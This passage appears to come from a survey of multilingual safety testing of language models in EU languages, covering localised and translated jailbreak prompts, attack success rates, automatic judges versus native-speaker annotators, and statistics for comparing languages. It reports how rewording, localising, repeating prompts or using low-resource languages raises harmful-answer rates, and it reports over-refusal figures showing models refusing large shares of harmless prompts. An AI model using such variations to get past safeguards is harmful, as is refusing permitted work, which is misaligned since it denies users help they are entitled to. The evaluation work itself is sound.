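Neuwinger and colleagues prepared a questionnaire in each of the 60 languages for volunteers with professional experience in fields such as AI safety and content moderation. They received 15 completed forms in 11 languages. Only six of these are official EU languages: Bulgarian, Croatian, English, French, German and Greek. No one rated the Latvian or Maltese prompts.

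Each form showed 20 prompts labelled harmful and 20 labelled harmless. The volunteers scored how natural the wording was and how well the cultural details fitted, and said whether each label was right. The average scores were 4.43 out of 5 for wording and 4.46 for cultural fit. The volunteers agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. They thought 19% of the prompts labelled harmless were harmful and were unsure about another 12%, often because a fictional or softened version still seemed to ask for something harmful.

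This affects over-refusal scores more than attack success rates. A model that judged prompts as the raters did would refuse about a fifth of those labelled harmless, and the test would count each refusal as a mistake.

The averages also hide large differences between languages. The raters endorsed 79 of 80 labels each in German and English, but only 24 of 40 in Croatian and 22 of 40 in Greek. The Greek rater gave the wording an average of 3.4, on a scale where 3 means "understandable but noticeably awkward in places". The Greek results could be due to one strict rater, since even the two Ukrainian raters gave the same assessment of the label on only 27 of 40 prompts. But Greek has more than a hundred times as much text in Common Crawl as Maltese, so the Maltese prompts are probably no better.

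### Localised against translated prompts

Neuwinger and colleagues compared generic and localised versions of the same frames in the same languages, and found that localising lowered the attack success rate for five of seven models on HarmBench requests and six of seven on WildGuardMix requests. The opposite might seem more likely, since safety training in English covers few Latvian or Bulgarian extremists. Averaged over languages, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B fell from 5.3% to 2.6% on HarmBench, and Gemma from 4.2% to 2.5%. These averages make the comparison look more precise than it is, because local content fitted only some of the frames, but the matched test also shows lower rates for most models.

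Apertus-8B was an exception, as its average rate rose on HarmBench from 10.1% to 12.2%, although it fell on WildGuardMix from 10.5% to 8.7%. On HarmBench, localising the prompts more than doubled the rate in German (7.7% to 16.9%) but hardly changed it in Latvian (9.9% to 9.1%) or Maltese (10.3% to 9.0%).

A possible explanation is that the name of a real extremist group acts as a warning sign for models that recognise it, and that larger models recognise more such names. Apertus 70B fits this explanation, since localising more than halved its rate on HarmBench, but the experiment did not test the explanation directly.

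Localising a prompt can also change what it asks for. In one Swiss German example, a prompt about refusing to hire older people became one about asylum seekers. In a German example, football fans harassing a referee became a real far-right movement harassing naturalised citizens. The localised request is arguably more serious than the generic one, yet both carry the harm label the judge gave the English original. Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge this and leave relabelling for later. Differences between generic and localised prompts therefore reflect severity as well as local knowledge.

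The researchers also ran a version of the comparison that kept the wording fixed and changed only the names. Generic and local names produced failures about equally often, but frequently on different requests. Of the requests that failed with at least one kind of name, 40% to 45% failed with both (a Jaccard index of 0.40 to 0.45). Roughly 25% failed only with local names, and around 30% failed only with generic ones.

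A tester who used only translated prompts would have missed those 25. But part of the gain may come from asking again with different content, since models often refused one generic version of a request and answered another. Olmo-3.1-32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave a harmful answer to the first version of a frame in 13.7% of cases, and to at least one version in 34.8%. A second batch of generic prompts would probably also have uncovered new failures. These results support writing several versions of every request and making some of them local.

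On the WildGuardMix jailbreaks, paraphrased frames produced more harmful answers than the main translation for all seven models, by up to 3.7 percentage points. On HarmBench they did not, probably because paraphrasing a short, direct request changes it very little.

Gemma wrote the cultural cards and Google's Gemini checked them, while the researchers reviewed by hand only the few languages they knew. The lists are short, with 19 to 68 entries per language in the training track, and a few entries fill a large share of the blanks. In Romanian, five names fill 59% of the localised blanks, compared with 35% in Latvian. Local knowledge matters most for requests about discrimination and other questions of fairness, but these make up only 14 of the evaluation track's 200 requests, and none concerns age.

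### Which sets cover which languages

The table compares MSafeTemp with the other test sets discussed so far.

| Test set | Official EU languages | Regional languages | Origin of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSafeTemp, evaluation track | All 24 (Brazilian Portuguese) | Basque, Catalan, Galician | Translated frames with generic and local content |
| MSafeTemp, training track | 22 (no Irish or Maltese) | None | As above, mostly jailbreaks |
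| Kanepajs and colleagues | All 24, but the translations are not public | None | Google Translate |
| RefusEU | English, German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian, Latvian | None | A language model wrote them in each language |
| M-ALERT | English, French, German, Italian, Spanish | None | Translated from English |
| *Schützen* | Bulgarian, German | None | Includes prompts specific to each country |

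Every official EU language now has at least one public set of test prompts. For eleven of them (Croatian, Danish, Dutch, Estonian, Finnish, Greek, Hungarian, Irish, Maltese, Romanian and Swedish), MSafeTemp is the only set in the table. Resource level does not explain this list well, since it includes Dutch, a high-resource language, and excludes Latvian, a low-resource one. Other multilingual collections, such as LinguaSafe and PolyGuard, may fill some of these gaps. None of the sets in the table covers smaller regional languages such as Breton or Sardinian.

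Publishing a test set also has risks. Kanepajs and colleagues withheld their translations because they did not want developers to train models on harmful material, especially in low-resource languages. Neuwinger and colleagues released everything under a permissive licence, behind a content warning that users must accept. Laboratories in Riga or Valletta can therefore run the test easily, but a developer can also train on the evaluation prompts, deliberately or by accident. A low attack success rate would then be weak evidence of how the model handles new requests, so testers also need some unpublished prompts.

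For Latvian, a tester can begin with both MSafeTemp and RefusEU and see whether their results agree. For Maltese, MSafeTemp is the obvious starting point, and a native speaker should read a sample before anyone relies on the scores. The volunteers in the human check had about half an hour for 40 prompts. At that pace, reading one version of each of the 200 harmful requests would take two and a half hours, and reading the 200 harmless counterparts would take as long again. The same person could then spend a day or two writing 50 to 100 private prompts about Maltese politics, migration and local hate speech, which an English original is least likely to cover.

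## Judging the answers: automatic judges and native speakers

A tester who sends 200 harmful requests in each of the EU's 24 official languages gets 4,800 answers. Hardly any team can read Maltese, Finnish and Greek, so the attack success rate usually includes the automatic judge's mistakes. In one Japanese check described below, those mistakes halved the rate.

### How an answer gets its label

One option is a safety classifier, a language model trained only to sort text into safe and unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 3 and the multilingual PolyGuard are examples. They need little compute, but their definition of harm comes mostly from their training, so the tester has little control over it.

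A general language model can do the same job if the tester writes the criteria into its prompt. The labels are then only as good as the criteria, as the Latvian advice on hiring a diverse workforce showed. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, had GPT-4o label each answer as safe, unsafe, or invalid if it made no sense. They did not translate the answers into English, because the judge was more accurate with the original languages in their preliminary experiments.

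A native speaker can apply the same criteria as an automatic judge and will also notice what a phrase implies locally. Native speakers are slower, though, and don't always agree with each other.

Testers can combine these methods. For the RefusEU scores, Krasnodębska and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard label every answer and used GPT-4o mini only where the two disagreed. This keeps the cost down but leaves any mistake that both classifiers make uncorrected. A native speaker can catch such mistakes by reading a sample of the answers.

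### The joint exercise of government testing bodies

The most useful comparison of an automatic judge with human readers comes from governments. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by members of an international network of public AI testing bodies. Singapore led the work, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. The tests date from around the beginning of 2025, and the network published the results in January 2026.

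The participants tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They chose languages for which one of the bodies had fluent readers. Only English and French are official EU languages. The full set had 699 prompts: 251 jailbreaks, 148 about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts, mostly by correcting machine translations.

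A third model, which the report does not name, judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators then answered the same two questions. Where they disagreed with the model, the published results use the human label. An answer could be acceptable without being a refusal, as long as it was relevant and did not enable or encourage harm.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The report does not specify which model got which score. The remaining 14.9% and 26.3% roughly correspond to attack success rates, although some of the prompts were harmless. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, but the result for every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English result.

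Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest of the five categories. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. Protection of intellectual property was the strongest in most languages. On privacy, English scored lower than the best of the other languages, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

On average across all tasks, French and English results differed by only about one percentage point. But both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on questions about private information, and 8 to 10 points better in English on jailbreaks. For French jailbreaks, the share of acceptable answers ranged from 20% to over 90%, depending on the technique.

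The published figures come from a single run per language, although the organisers had repeated the English and Japanese runs beforehand and found them consistent enough. Most languages had few annotators, and Farsi and Telugu had one each. The prompts were translations, and the translators were told to leave personal names unchanged, so a Telugu or Farsi prompt could contain names in Latin script. Some teams also used only part of the prompt set. The Cantonese and Farsi teams, for example, left out the jailbreaks, so their overall results are not comparable with the French ones.

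### Where the judge and the annotators disagreed

The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and no more than 5% in each of the other four languages. Resource level does not explain this order, since Japanese had the most disagreement and Malay and Kiswahili were among the four languages with the least.

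The rates probably overstate the problem for someone who only wants an attack success rate, because they seem to combine disagreements about whether an answer was acceptable with disagreements about whether it was a refusal. In French, the judge and the annotators disagreed on acceptability in 3% of cases, and on refusal in 8% of the cases outside the jailbreak set. The published Japanese tables, which cover both models' answers to 400 prompts, show the same pattern, with disagreement on refusal for 159 of the 800 answers (20%) and on acceptability for 59 (7%).

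Refusals are hard to label partly because models word them differently in different languages. According to Vij and colleagues, the models avoided direct rejections in French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi, where a blunt "no" can seem impolite. The judge recognised Farsi refusals only when they came at the start of the answer. Such a mistake distorts the refusal rate and would distort an over-refusal score, but it does not change the attack success rate.

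Disagreements about acceptability matter more. They arose most often when an answer opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on another person's hair. The model raised legal concerns but also explained what the test would require. The automatic judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, while the annotator rejected it because its detail and tone seemed to endorse the plan.

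This is probably more a problem with the criteria than with the judge's grasp of languages, because it also happened in English. The human annotators had trouble with it too. The Cantonese annotator found it questionable that an answer with a disclaimer and enabling details about faking videos of a public figure was acceptable under the guidelines. A tester can avoid some of this by separately asking the judge whether the answer gives usable help, regardless of any warning before it.

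The judge also made plain mistakes. One French prompt told a model to keep a password secret. The model refused to reveal it but gave the password in the same sentence, and the judge ruled that the model had kept the secret. In Farsi, the judge rejected a story about a man with an Afghan name who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but it accepted the English version, in which the man has a Western name.

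The human labels weren't fully reliable either. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and sometimes a reviewer changed a label on second reading. In one comparison of answers with similar content, the French annotator thought the instructions were detailed enough to use, but the English annotator did not. The Korean team suggested replacing the yes-or-no label with several grades of harm.

### How many harmful answers a judge can miss

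The Japanese tables allow a direct count of the judge's misses. Each model answered the same 400 prompts, none from the jailbreak set. The last three rows are calculated from the published counts.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to the annotators | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable according to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Unacceptable answers the judge accepted | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable answers the judge rejected | 0 | 0 |
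| Share of unacceptable answers the judge caught | 51% | 37% |
| Agreement on acceptability | 90% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The judge rated 10.3% of Model 1's answers unacceptable, while the annotators rated 20.3% unacceptable. For Model 2, the figures were 2.8% and 7.5%. The judge's command of Japanese probably does not fully explain the gap, since 62% of the answers in this test were in English.

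The agreement of 95% for Model 2 looks reassuring, but the judge missed almost two-thirds of the model's unacceptable answers. Agreement is high because most answers are acceptable and both sides say so. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each kept its own overall proportions of labels but assigned them at random. For Model 2 it is 90.2%, so kappa is (95.3 − 90.2) / (100 − 90.2), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

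Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found the same problem when they tested six general models as judges in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They machine-translated about 350 English questions and GPT-4o mini's answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, then checked whether each judge gave an answer the same label in every language. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle more than two sets of labels.

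On questions about violence and other crimes, four of the six judges reached an alpha of 0.75 or more for whether an answer was safe. On questions about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, no judge exceeded 0.58. Cohere's Command A gave matching safety labels 98.7% of the time on these questions, but its alpha was 0.09 because it gave nearly every answer the same label.

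The judges also disagreed with one another. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice in regulated fields unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges were more lenient. A model's score for this kind of harm can therefore depend more on the choice of judge than on the model. The study had no human labels, so it cannot show which judge was right.

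### Correcting a score for judge error

If a tester knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, the attack success rate can be corrected. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge labels harmful. Specificity is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmless. The observed rate then consists of the harmful answers the judge caught plus the harmless ones it flagged by mistake:

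observed = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge labels 10% of a model's answers harmful and has a sensitivity of 80%. The table shows what the correction implies for 1,000 answers at two specificities. All these inputs are invented.

| Specificity | Answers flagged | Of these, really harmful | Of these, false alarms | Harmful answers missed | Corrected rate |
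|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 100 | 82 | 18 | 21 | 10.3% |
| 92% | 100 | 22 | 78 | 6 | 2.8% |

With 98% specificity, the false alarms and misses nearly cancel out, so the corrected rate is close to the observed one. With 92%, most of the flagged answers are false alarms. This difference of six percentage points, which is easy to overlook in a small check, changes the corrected rate almost fourfold. At 90% the formula gives a true rate of zero, and below that a negative one, which means that at least one of the inputs is wrong.

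Specificity matters most when a model is fairly safe, because nearly all its answers are harmless and the judge could wrongly flag any of them. A judge with 98% specificity would produce an attack success rate of 2% for a model that never gave a harmful answer. The RefusEU rates for gpt-oss-20b are all below 2%, so they could consist largely of false alarms. Sensitivity matters more when harmful answers are common.

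The formula assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the answers people checked and on the answers to which the correction is applied. This assumption failed in the Japanese data. Correcting Model 2's observed rate of 2.8% with the judge's sensitivity on Model 1 (51%) would have given 5.4%, but the annotators found 7.5%. The reason may have been that Model 2 put warnings in front of harmful help more often. Error rates measured in English are even less likely to hold in Latvian, so testers should measure them for each language and, where possible, for each model.

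The perfect specificity in the Japanese tables also deserves some suspicion because the annotators could see the judge's label and the model's name. They could easily have gone along with the judge when it had already called an answer unacceptable. The Japanese team recommends hiding this information in future.

### What is known about judges in smaller EU languages

Very little is known about how reliable automatic judges are across Europe's languages, mainly because researchers tend to check them in the languages that need it least. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used language models as judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Eight of them did not compare the judge with human labels or other reference answers. Four of the 33 judged safety or toxicity, and three of those four made no such comparison. Another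 paper built a judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but checked it against human ratings only in English.

The review also cites a study by Fu and Liu that measured how consistent judges were across 25 languages. The average Fleiss' kappa, which also corrects for chance, was about 0.3, and consistency was particularly poor in low-resource languages. Neither a larger judge nor more multilingual training directly improved consistency. Newer models may be better judges than the ones in these studies, but that also needs checking.

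There is some direct evidence for the larger EU languages. Atil and colleagues had native speakers label 100 answers per language, including answers to jailbreaks, to verify GPT-4o's labels. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 in English, 0.82 in Spanish and 0.72 in German. A common rule of thumb treats 0.80 as reliable and 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions, so the German score meets only the lower threshold. Atil and colleagues call these scores "interannotator agreement" and do not make clear whether GPT-4o counts as one of the annotators. They were still looking for a Swahili speaker when they released the paper, so nobody had verified the Swahili labels.

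RefusEU comes closest to providing evidence for Latvian, Lithuanian and Slovenian. Its training data include answers that at least one of the two classifiers had labelled unsafe. A researcher read 100 of these answers per language, machine-translated into English, and judged whether each was really dangerous. The reviewer confirmed 96 in Polish, 93 in English, 92 in Slovenian, 74 in Lithuanian, 63 in both Latvian and French, and 57 in German. The classifiers' false alarms therefore vary widely between languages, but they don't follow resource level, since German had more than Latvian.

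The audit has several weaknesses. Translation may have hidden some of the harm, and the reviewer could answer "unsure". The rule for the training data was also looser than the one behind the RefusEU scores, where GPT-4o mini settles disagreements, so false alarms are probably rarer in the scores. Even if the audit's Latvian figure applied in full to the scores, Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate in Latvian would fall from 34.6% to about 22%, far above its 0.6% in English. The safety weakness in Latvian is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

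The audit also did not measure sensitivity, since the reviewer did not look for harmful answers among those both classifiers had passed as safe. None of the studies above measures a safety judge's sensitivity in Latvian, Irish, Maltese, Estonian or any other small official language, and low sensitivity was the judge's main weakness in the Japanese tables.

### How many answers a native speaker should read

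If a test has 200 or 300 answers per language, a native speaker should read all of them. At two minutes per answer, which is a guess, 200 answers take just under seven hours. The automatic judge's labels are then useful mainly as a second opinion.

For a larger test, the speaker should read 300 answers per model and language, drawn at random from two groups: 100 from those the judge labelled harmful (or all of them, if there are fewer) and 200 from the rest. If the judge labels 5% of a model's answers harmful, a simple random sample of 300 would include only about 15 of them, too few to show how common false alarms are.

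Sampling flagged and passed answers separately also makes the correction simpler. Suppose, again with invented results, that a model answers MSafeTemp's roughly 2,900 generic harmful prompts in Greek and the judge labels 10% of the answers harmful. The speaker checks 100 of the flagged answers and confirms that 80 are harmful, then checks 200 of the passed answers and finds 6 harmful, or 3%. The corrected rate is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.03, or 10.7%, with no need to estimate the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

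The native speaker reads mostly answers the judge passed, because each mistake found there represents many others. If the speaker finds no harmful answer among 200, the true share is probably below 1.5%; with 100 answers, the limit would be 3%. In the Japanese tables, the annotators found that 11% of the answers the judge had accepted for Model 1 were unacceptable, as were 5% for Model 2. A sample of 200 from each model would have included about 22 and 10 such answers, enough to show that the judge's score was far too low.

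The tester should shuffle the two groups together and hide the judge's labels and the model's name from the speaker. A second speaker should independently label at least 50 of the same answers, so that the tester knows how much two people agree before attributing disagreements to the judge's errors. At two minutes each, the 300 answers take ten hours, so checking one model in the 14 languages suggested earlier would take about 140 hours, plus about 23 for the second speakers.

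Any remaining time is best spent on answers that contain a warning, because the judge in the joint exercise made mistakes most often on these. A judge can pick them out if the tester adds a question about warnings to its criteria. These extra answers should not count towards the corrected rate, because they are not a random sample.

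## Comparing scores between languages

If a model gives harmful answers to 12% of Latvian prompts and 5% of English ones, its safeguards may be weaker in Latvian, or the gap may be due to chance. Equal rates would not show that the safeguards are equally strong, because a model that barely understands Latvian gives few harmful answers in it. A tester therefore needs to measure the attack success rate, over-refusal, language consistency and the share of incoherent answers in each language.

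### Refusing too much

A model can get a low attack success rate by refusing almost everything. The regressions by Kanepajs and colleagues imply the following rates for a language that makes up 1% of Common Crawl, such as Czech.

| Model | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.3% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.4% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 6.2% | 63% |
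| Mistral Large 2 | 7.4% | 39% |

The harmless prompts in this test are meant to look suspicious, so the models would refuse far fewer ordinary questions. Mistral Large 2 gave harmful answers most often but refused harmless requests least often, so these figures alone don't show whether Claude is better than Mistral at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Comparing Llama with GPT-4o is easier because Llama did better on both rates.

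Comparing a model's safety in two languages requires looking at both attack success rate and over-refusal. If the attack success rate falls from 8% in English to 3% in Slovak while over-refusal rises from 15% to 45%, the model is probably just more cautious in Slovak.

The English over-refusal rate is a poor substitute for measuring over-refusal in each language. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that Meta's LLaMA2 models generally refused more harmless prompts in Japanese and Chinese than in Italian and French. The over-refusal rate also helps to explain a high attack success rate. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), models often answered harmful requests in low-resource languages, and refused only 9.8% of the harmless ones on average. This suggests that they were still following instructions, since a model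 that had stopped would have handled both kinds of request badly. MSafeTemp's raters found that some prompts labelled harmless were doubtful, so a small difference in over-refusal means little.

### Answering in the wrong language

On RefusEU, gpt-oss-20b had a very low attack success rate (0.98% on average) and very low language consistency. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that it almost always refused with the same English sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Only 13.4% of its answers to Latvian prompts were in Latvian, and 0.95% of its answers to German prompts were in German.

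Neither measure shows whether a Latvian speaker can use the model. RefusEU contains only harmful prompts, so its consistency figures mostly describe the language of refusals. Refusing a harmful Latvian request in English is a small inconvenience, but answering a harmless Latvian question in English is a real failure. RefusEU could not detect that failure or measure over-refusal. Testers should therefore report language consistency separately for harmful and harmless prompts.

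High language consistency can also mislead, because a model can answer in the right language but write it poorly. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.9% of RefusEU's Latvian prompts in Latvian. But when an automatic judge rated its answers to 50 everyday prompts per language, fluency averaged 1.7 out of 5 in Latvian and 4.2 in English. Despite its poor Latvian, the model's attack success rate was higher in Latvian than in any other RefusEU language.

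### Answering incoherently

The clearest measurements of incoherent answers come from African languages. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels each answer to a harmful prompt as harmful, refused or deflected. A deflected answer neither helps nor refuses, usually because the model has misunderstood the prompt. The table compares English with the average of six African languages.

| | English | African languages |
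|---|---|---|
| Harmful, average of 16 models | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| Refused, average of 16 models | 78.1% | 62.7% |
| Deflected, average of 16 models | 6.1% | 20.1% |
| Harmful, GPT-3.5 | 39.9% | 38.1% |
| Refused, GPT-3.5 | 56.3% | 17.8% |
| Deflected, GPT-3.5 | 3.8% | 44.1% |

GPT-3.5 had about the same attack success rate in the African languages as in English, although it refused less than a third as often. Harmful answers did not rise because the model failed to understand more of the prompts, so attack success rate alone does not show the drop in refusals.

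A better model can therefore look less safe. On one set of Amharic prompts, deflections fell from 50% for Grok-3 to 27% for the newer Grok-4.3, while harmful answers rose from 13% to 18%. Developers of public European models will probably see something similar if they improve a model's Maltese without also training it to refuse harmful requests in Maltese.

Token limits can also spoil answers by cutting them off. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer cut off 10% of one model's responses, and that this share varied by 6.8 percentage points between versions of the prompts. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens reduced the share of responses cut off to 0.8%. Low-resource languages often need more tokens per word, so a limit that suits English may cut off many answers in Irish.

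### How far chance can move a score

A different sample of prompts would have given a slightly different rate. The usual way to express this is a 95% interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. The Wilson interval works well for rates close to zero:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96. The interval runs from 5.5% to 17.4% for 10 harmful answers to 100 prompts, and from 8.5% to 11.7% for 140 harmful answers to 1,400 prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that small evaluations make comparisons unreliable because their intervals are this wide.

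The number of prompts depends on the smallest gap the tester wants to find. For true rates of 5% and 10%, a common approximation is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The result is about 431 prompts per language. The table uses a slightly more exact formula, which gives 435. The table's last column adjusts for comparing 23 languages with English, as explained below.

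| True rates | Prompts per language, one comparison | Prompts per language, 23 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | 140 | 275 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 | 845 |
| 5% and 7% | 2,210 | 4,300 |

RefusEU's 1,400 prompts per language are enough for the first two rows, but the 100 prompts used by Kanepajs and colleagues are too few for any row. Their fitted rates for Mistral Large 2 were 7.9% in Swedish and 17% in Irish, and a direct comparison with 100 prompts in each language would miss a gap of that size about half the time. They detected the overall trend by fitting one curve to 2,400 answers, though they acknowledge that the small number of prompts may have affected the significance of their results.

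A set such as MSafeTemp, with about 14.5 versions of each of its 200 harmful requests per language, needs an adjustment. The effective number of prompts is roughly:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

In this formula, m is the number of versions per request, and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ were 0.5, which is a guess, MSafeTemp's roughly 2,900 prompts would give as much information as about 375 independent ones. Testers can avoid guessing ρ by using a bootstrap. They draw 200 requests at random, allowing repeats and including every version of each request, then recalculate the rate. They repeat this thousands of times, and the interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

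These intervals account for the sampling of prompts but not for the judge's mistakes. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example of a judge that is 80% accurate on each of two systems. Both systems have a true rate of 50%, but the rates measured with this judge are 46% for one and 60% for the other.

### Testing 24 languages at once

At the usual 5% threshold, a test has a 1 in 20 chance of finding a difference where none exists. If a model is equally safe in English and 23 other languages, a tester who compares each of the 23 with English has up to a 69% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²³). Comparing every language with every other takes 276 tests and would produce about 14 false alarms on average.

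The Holm correction, which Kanepajs and colleagues used for their regressions, reduces this risk. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and checks whether the smallest is below 0.05/23, the next below 0.05/22, and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value that fails and treats that comparison and all later ones as unproven.

Zhou and colleagues show how much correcting for multiple tests can change a result. They compared how often models refused two translations of the same 190 harmful requests. Because the requests were the same, they could use a paired test, which uses only the requests where the model refused one translation but not the other. In one comparison, the model refused only the first translation of 12 requests and only the second translation of two, a gap of 5.3 percentage points. Two other comparisons gave gaps of the same size. The p-values were 0.013,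 0.013 and 0.021, so each gap would have been significant if tested alone. After the Holm correction for six planned tests, all three adjusted p-values were 0.065, which is not significant. In a later exploratory test on the same requests, the gap for Mistral Small 4 was 13.7 points and remained significant after correction.

The correction also makes it easier to miss a weak language. For safety work, it makes sense to publish a claim that Slovenian is weaker than English only if the difference holds after correction, but to retest any language that looks weak before correction.

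### Averages and the worst language

A model's average over languages can hide a serious weakness in one of them. On RefusEU, Llama-3.1-8B has an average attack success rate of 10.3%, but its rate is 0.6% in English and 34.6% in Latvian. Mistral-Nemo's average is about three times as high, at 31.6%, but its Latvian rate of 31.7% is slightly lower than Llama's. A Latvian ministry that chose Llama for its lower average would therefore not get a safer model for use in Latvian.

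Weighting the average by number of speakers makes the problem worse. Latvian, Irish and Maltese together have about 0.5% of the EU's first-language speakers. If a model went from refusing every harmful prompt in these languages to answering all of them, the weighted average would rise by about half a percentage point.

Testers should therefore report the worst language's score next to the average. But the worst score is partly due to chance. If a model's true rate were 10% in all 24 languages and the tester used 100 prompts in each, the highest measured rate would be about 16% on average. Testing the worst-scoring language again with new prompts shows how much of the weakness is real.

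### Why one run is not enough

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a prompt in one run and answer it in the next. Some studies report the share of all answers that are harmful. Others report the share of prompts that produce a harmful answer in at least one of several tries, which is higher and grows with the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues put the same 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 models 49 times. The share of harmful answers stayed near 20% at all but the highest randomness settings, while the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer rose with randomness.

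Two languages can also have the same rate of harmful answers in a single run but very different rates over repeated runs. Suppose a model always gives harmful answers to 10 of 100 Danish prompts and never to the other 90, while each of the 100 Estonian prompts has a 10% chance of a harmful answer. A single run gives about 10% in both languages. After ten runs, 10% of the Danish prompts have produced at least one harmful answer, compared with about 65% of the Estonian ones. The Estonian weakness is worse for an openly released model, because anyone can repeat a prompt as often as they like.

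Running each prompt five times at the settings ordinary users have would show most of this variation. Repeated runs are not a substitute for adding more prompts, because each run uses the same requests.

### A score sheet for one language

The sheet below uses invented numbers for a hypothetical model in Latvian, with English for comparison. Each language has 500 separate harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, and the percentages come from the first run unless the row is labelled otherwise.

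| Measure | Latvian | 95% interval | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmful prompts* | | | |
| Harmful answers (attack success rate) | 12.0% | 9.4–15.1% | 5.0% |
| Refusals | 73.0% | 68.9–76.7% | 88.0% |
| Other safe answers | 6.0% | 4.2–8.4% | 6.0% |
| Incoherent or cut-off answers | 9.0% | 6.8–11.8% | 1.0% |
| Attack success rate after a native speaker's check | 13.4% | about 10–17% | 5.4% |
| Language consistency | 80.0% | 76.3–83.3% | 100% |
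| *Harmless prompts* | | | |
| Over-refusal | 14.0% | 11.2–17.3% | 12.0% |
| Language consistency | 88.0% | 84.9–90.6% | 100% |
| *Five runs, harmful prompts* | | | |
| Lowest and highest attack success rate | 10.8–13.4% | | 4.4–5.8% |
| Prompts with at least one harmful answer | 23.6% | | 9.2% |

The gap between 12% and 5% is unlikely to be due to chance, since its p-value is about 0.002 even after multiplying by 23 for the number of comparisons. Over-refusal differs by only two points between the languages, and 500 prompts are too few to tell whether that difference is real. The 9% of answers that are incoherent could become harmful if the next version of the model writes better Latvian. If all of them did, the attack success rate would be 21%.

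## What safety tests of public European models have found

Safety scores in more than one language have been published for two public European models, Salamandra and Apertus. In both cases the testers work for an institution that built the model, and an automatic judge labelled the answers. The two tests use different prompts and judges, so the scores cannot be used to tell which model is safer.

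### Salamandra in English, Spanish and Catalan

The *Salamandra Technical Report* describes an adversarial test of the instruction-tuned 7B model. The developers randomly selected 500 prompts from each of three collections: direct harmful instructions, crowdworkers' opening messages in attempts to provoke a chatbot, and prompts written by human annotators. A translation model produced all the Catalan prompts. Salamandra answered each prompt three times at a fairly high randomness setting, and Llama Guard 3 labelled each prompt-answer pair as safe or unsafe.

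The model was weakest on child sexual exploitation and defamation, where the attack success rate reached 86%. The rate was between 40% and 60% for violent crime, non-violent crime, self-harm and sexual content, and below 40% for hate and indiscriminate weapons. The developers had trained the model only to follow instructions, and they call its lack of alignment with human preferences a major limitation.

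Salamandra's rates in Spanish were similar to or lower than those in English. Cohere's Aya 23 8B, which the developers tested in the same way, resisted attacks better in English than in Spanish. Aya was more resistant than Salamandra overall, but the gap was smaller in Spanish.

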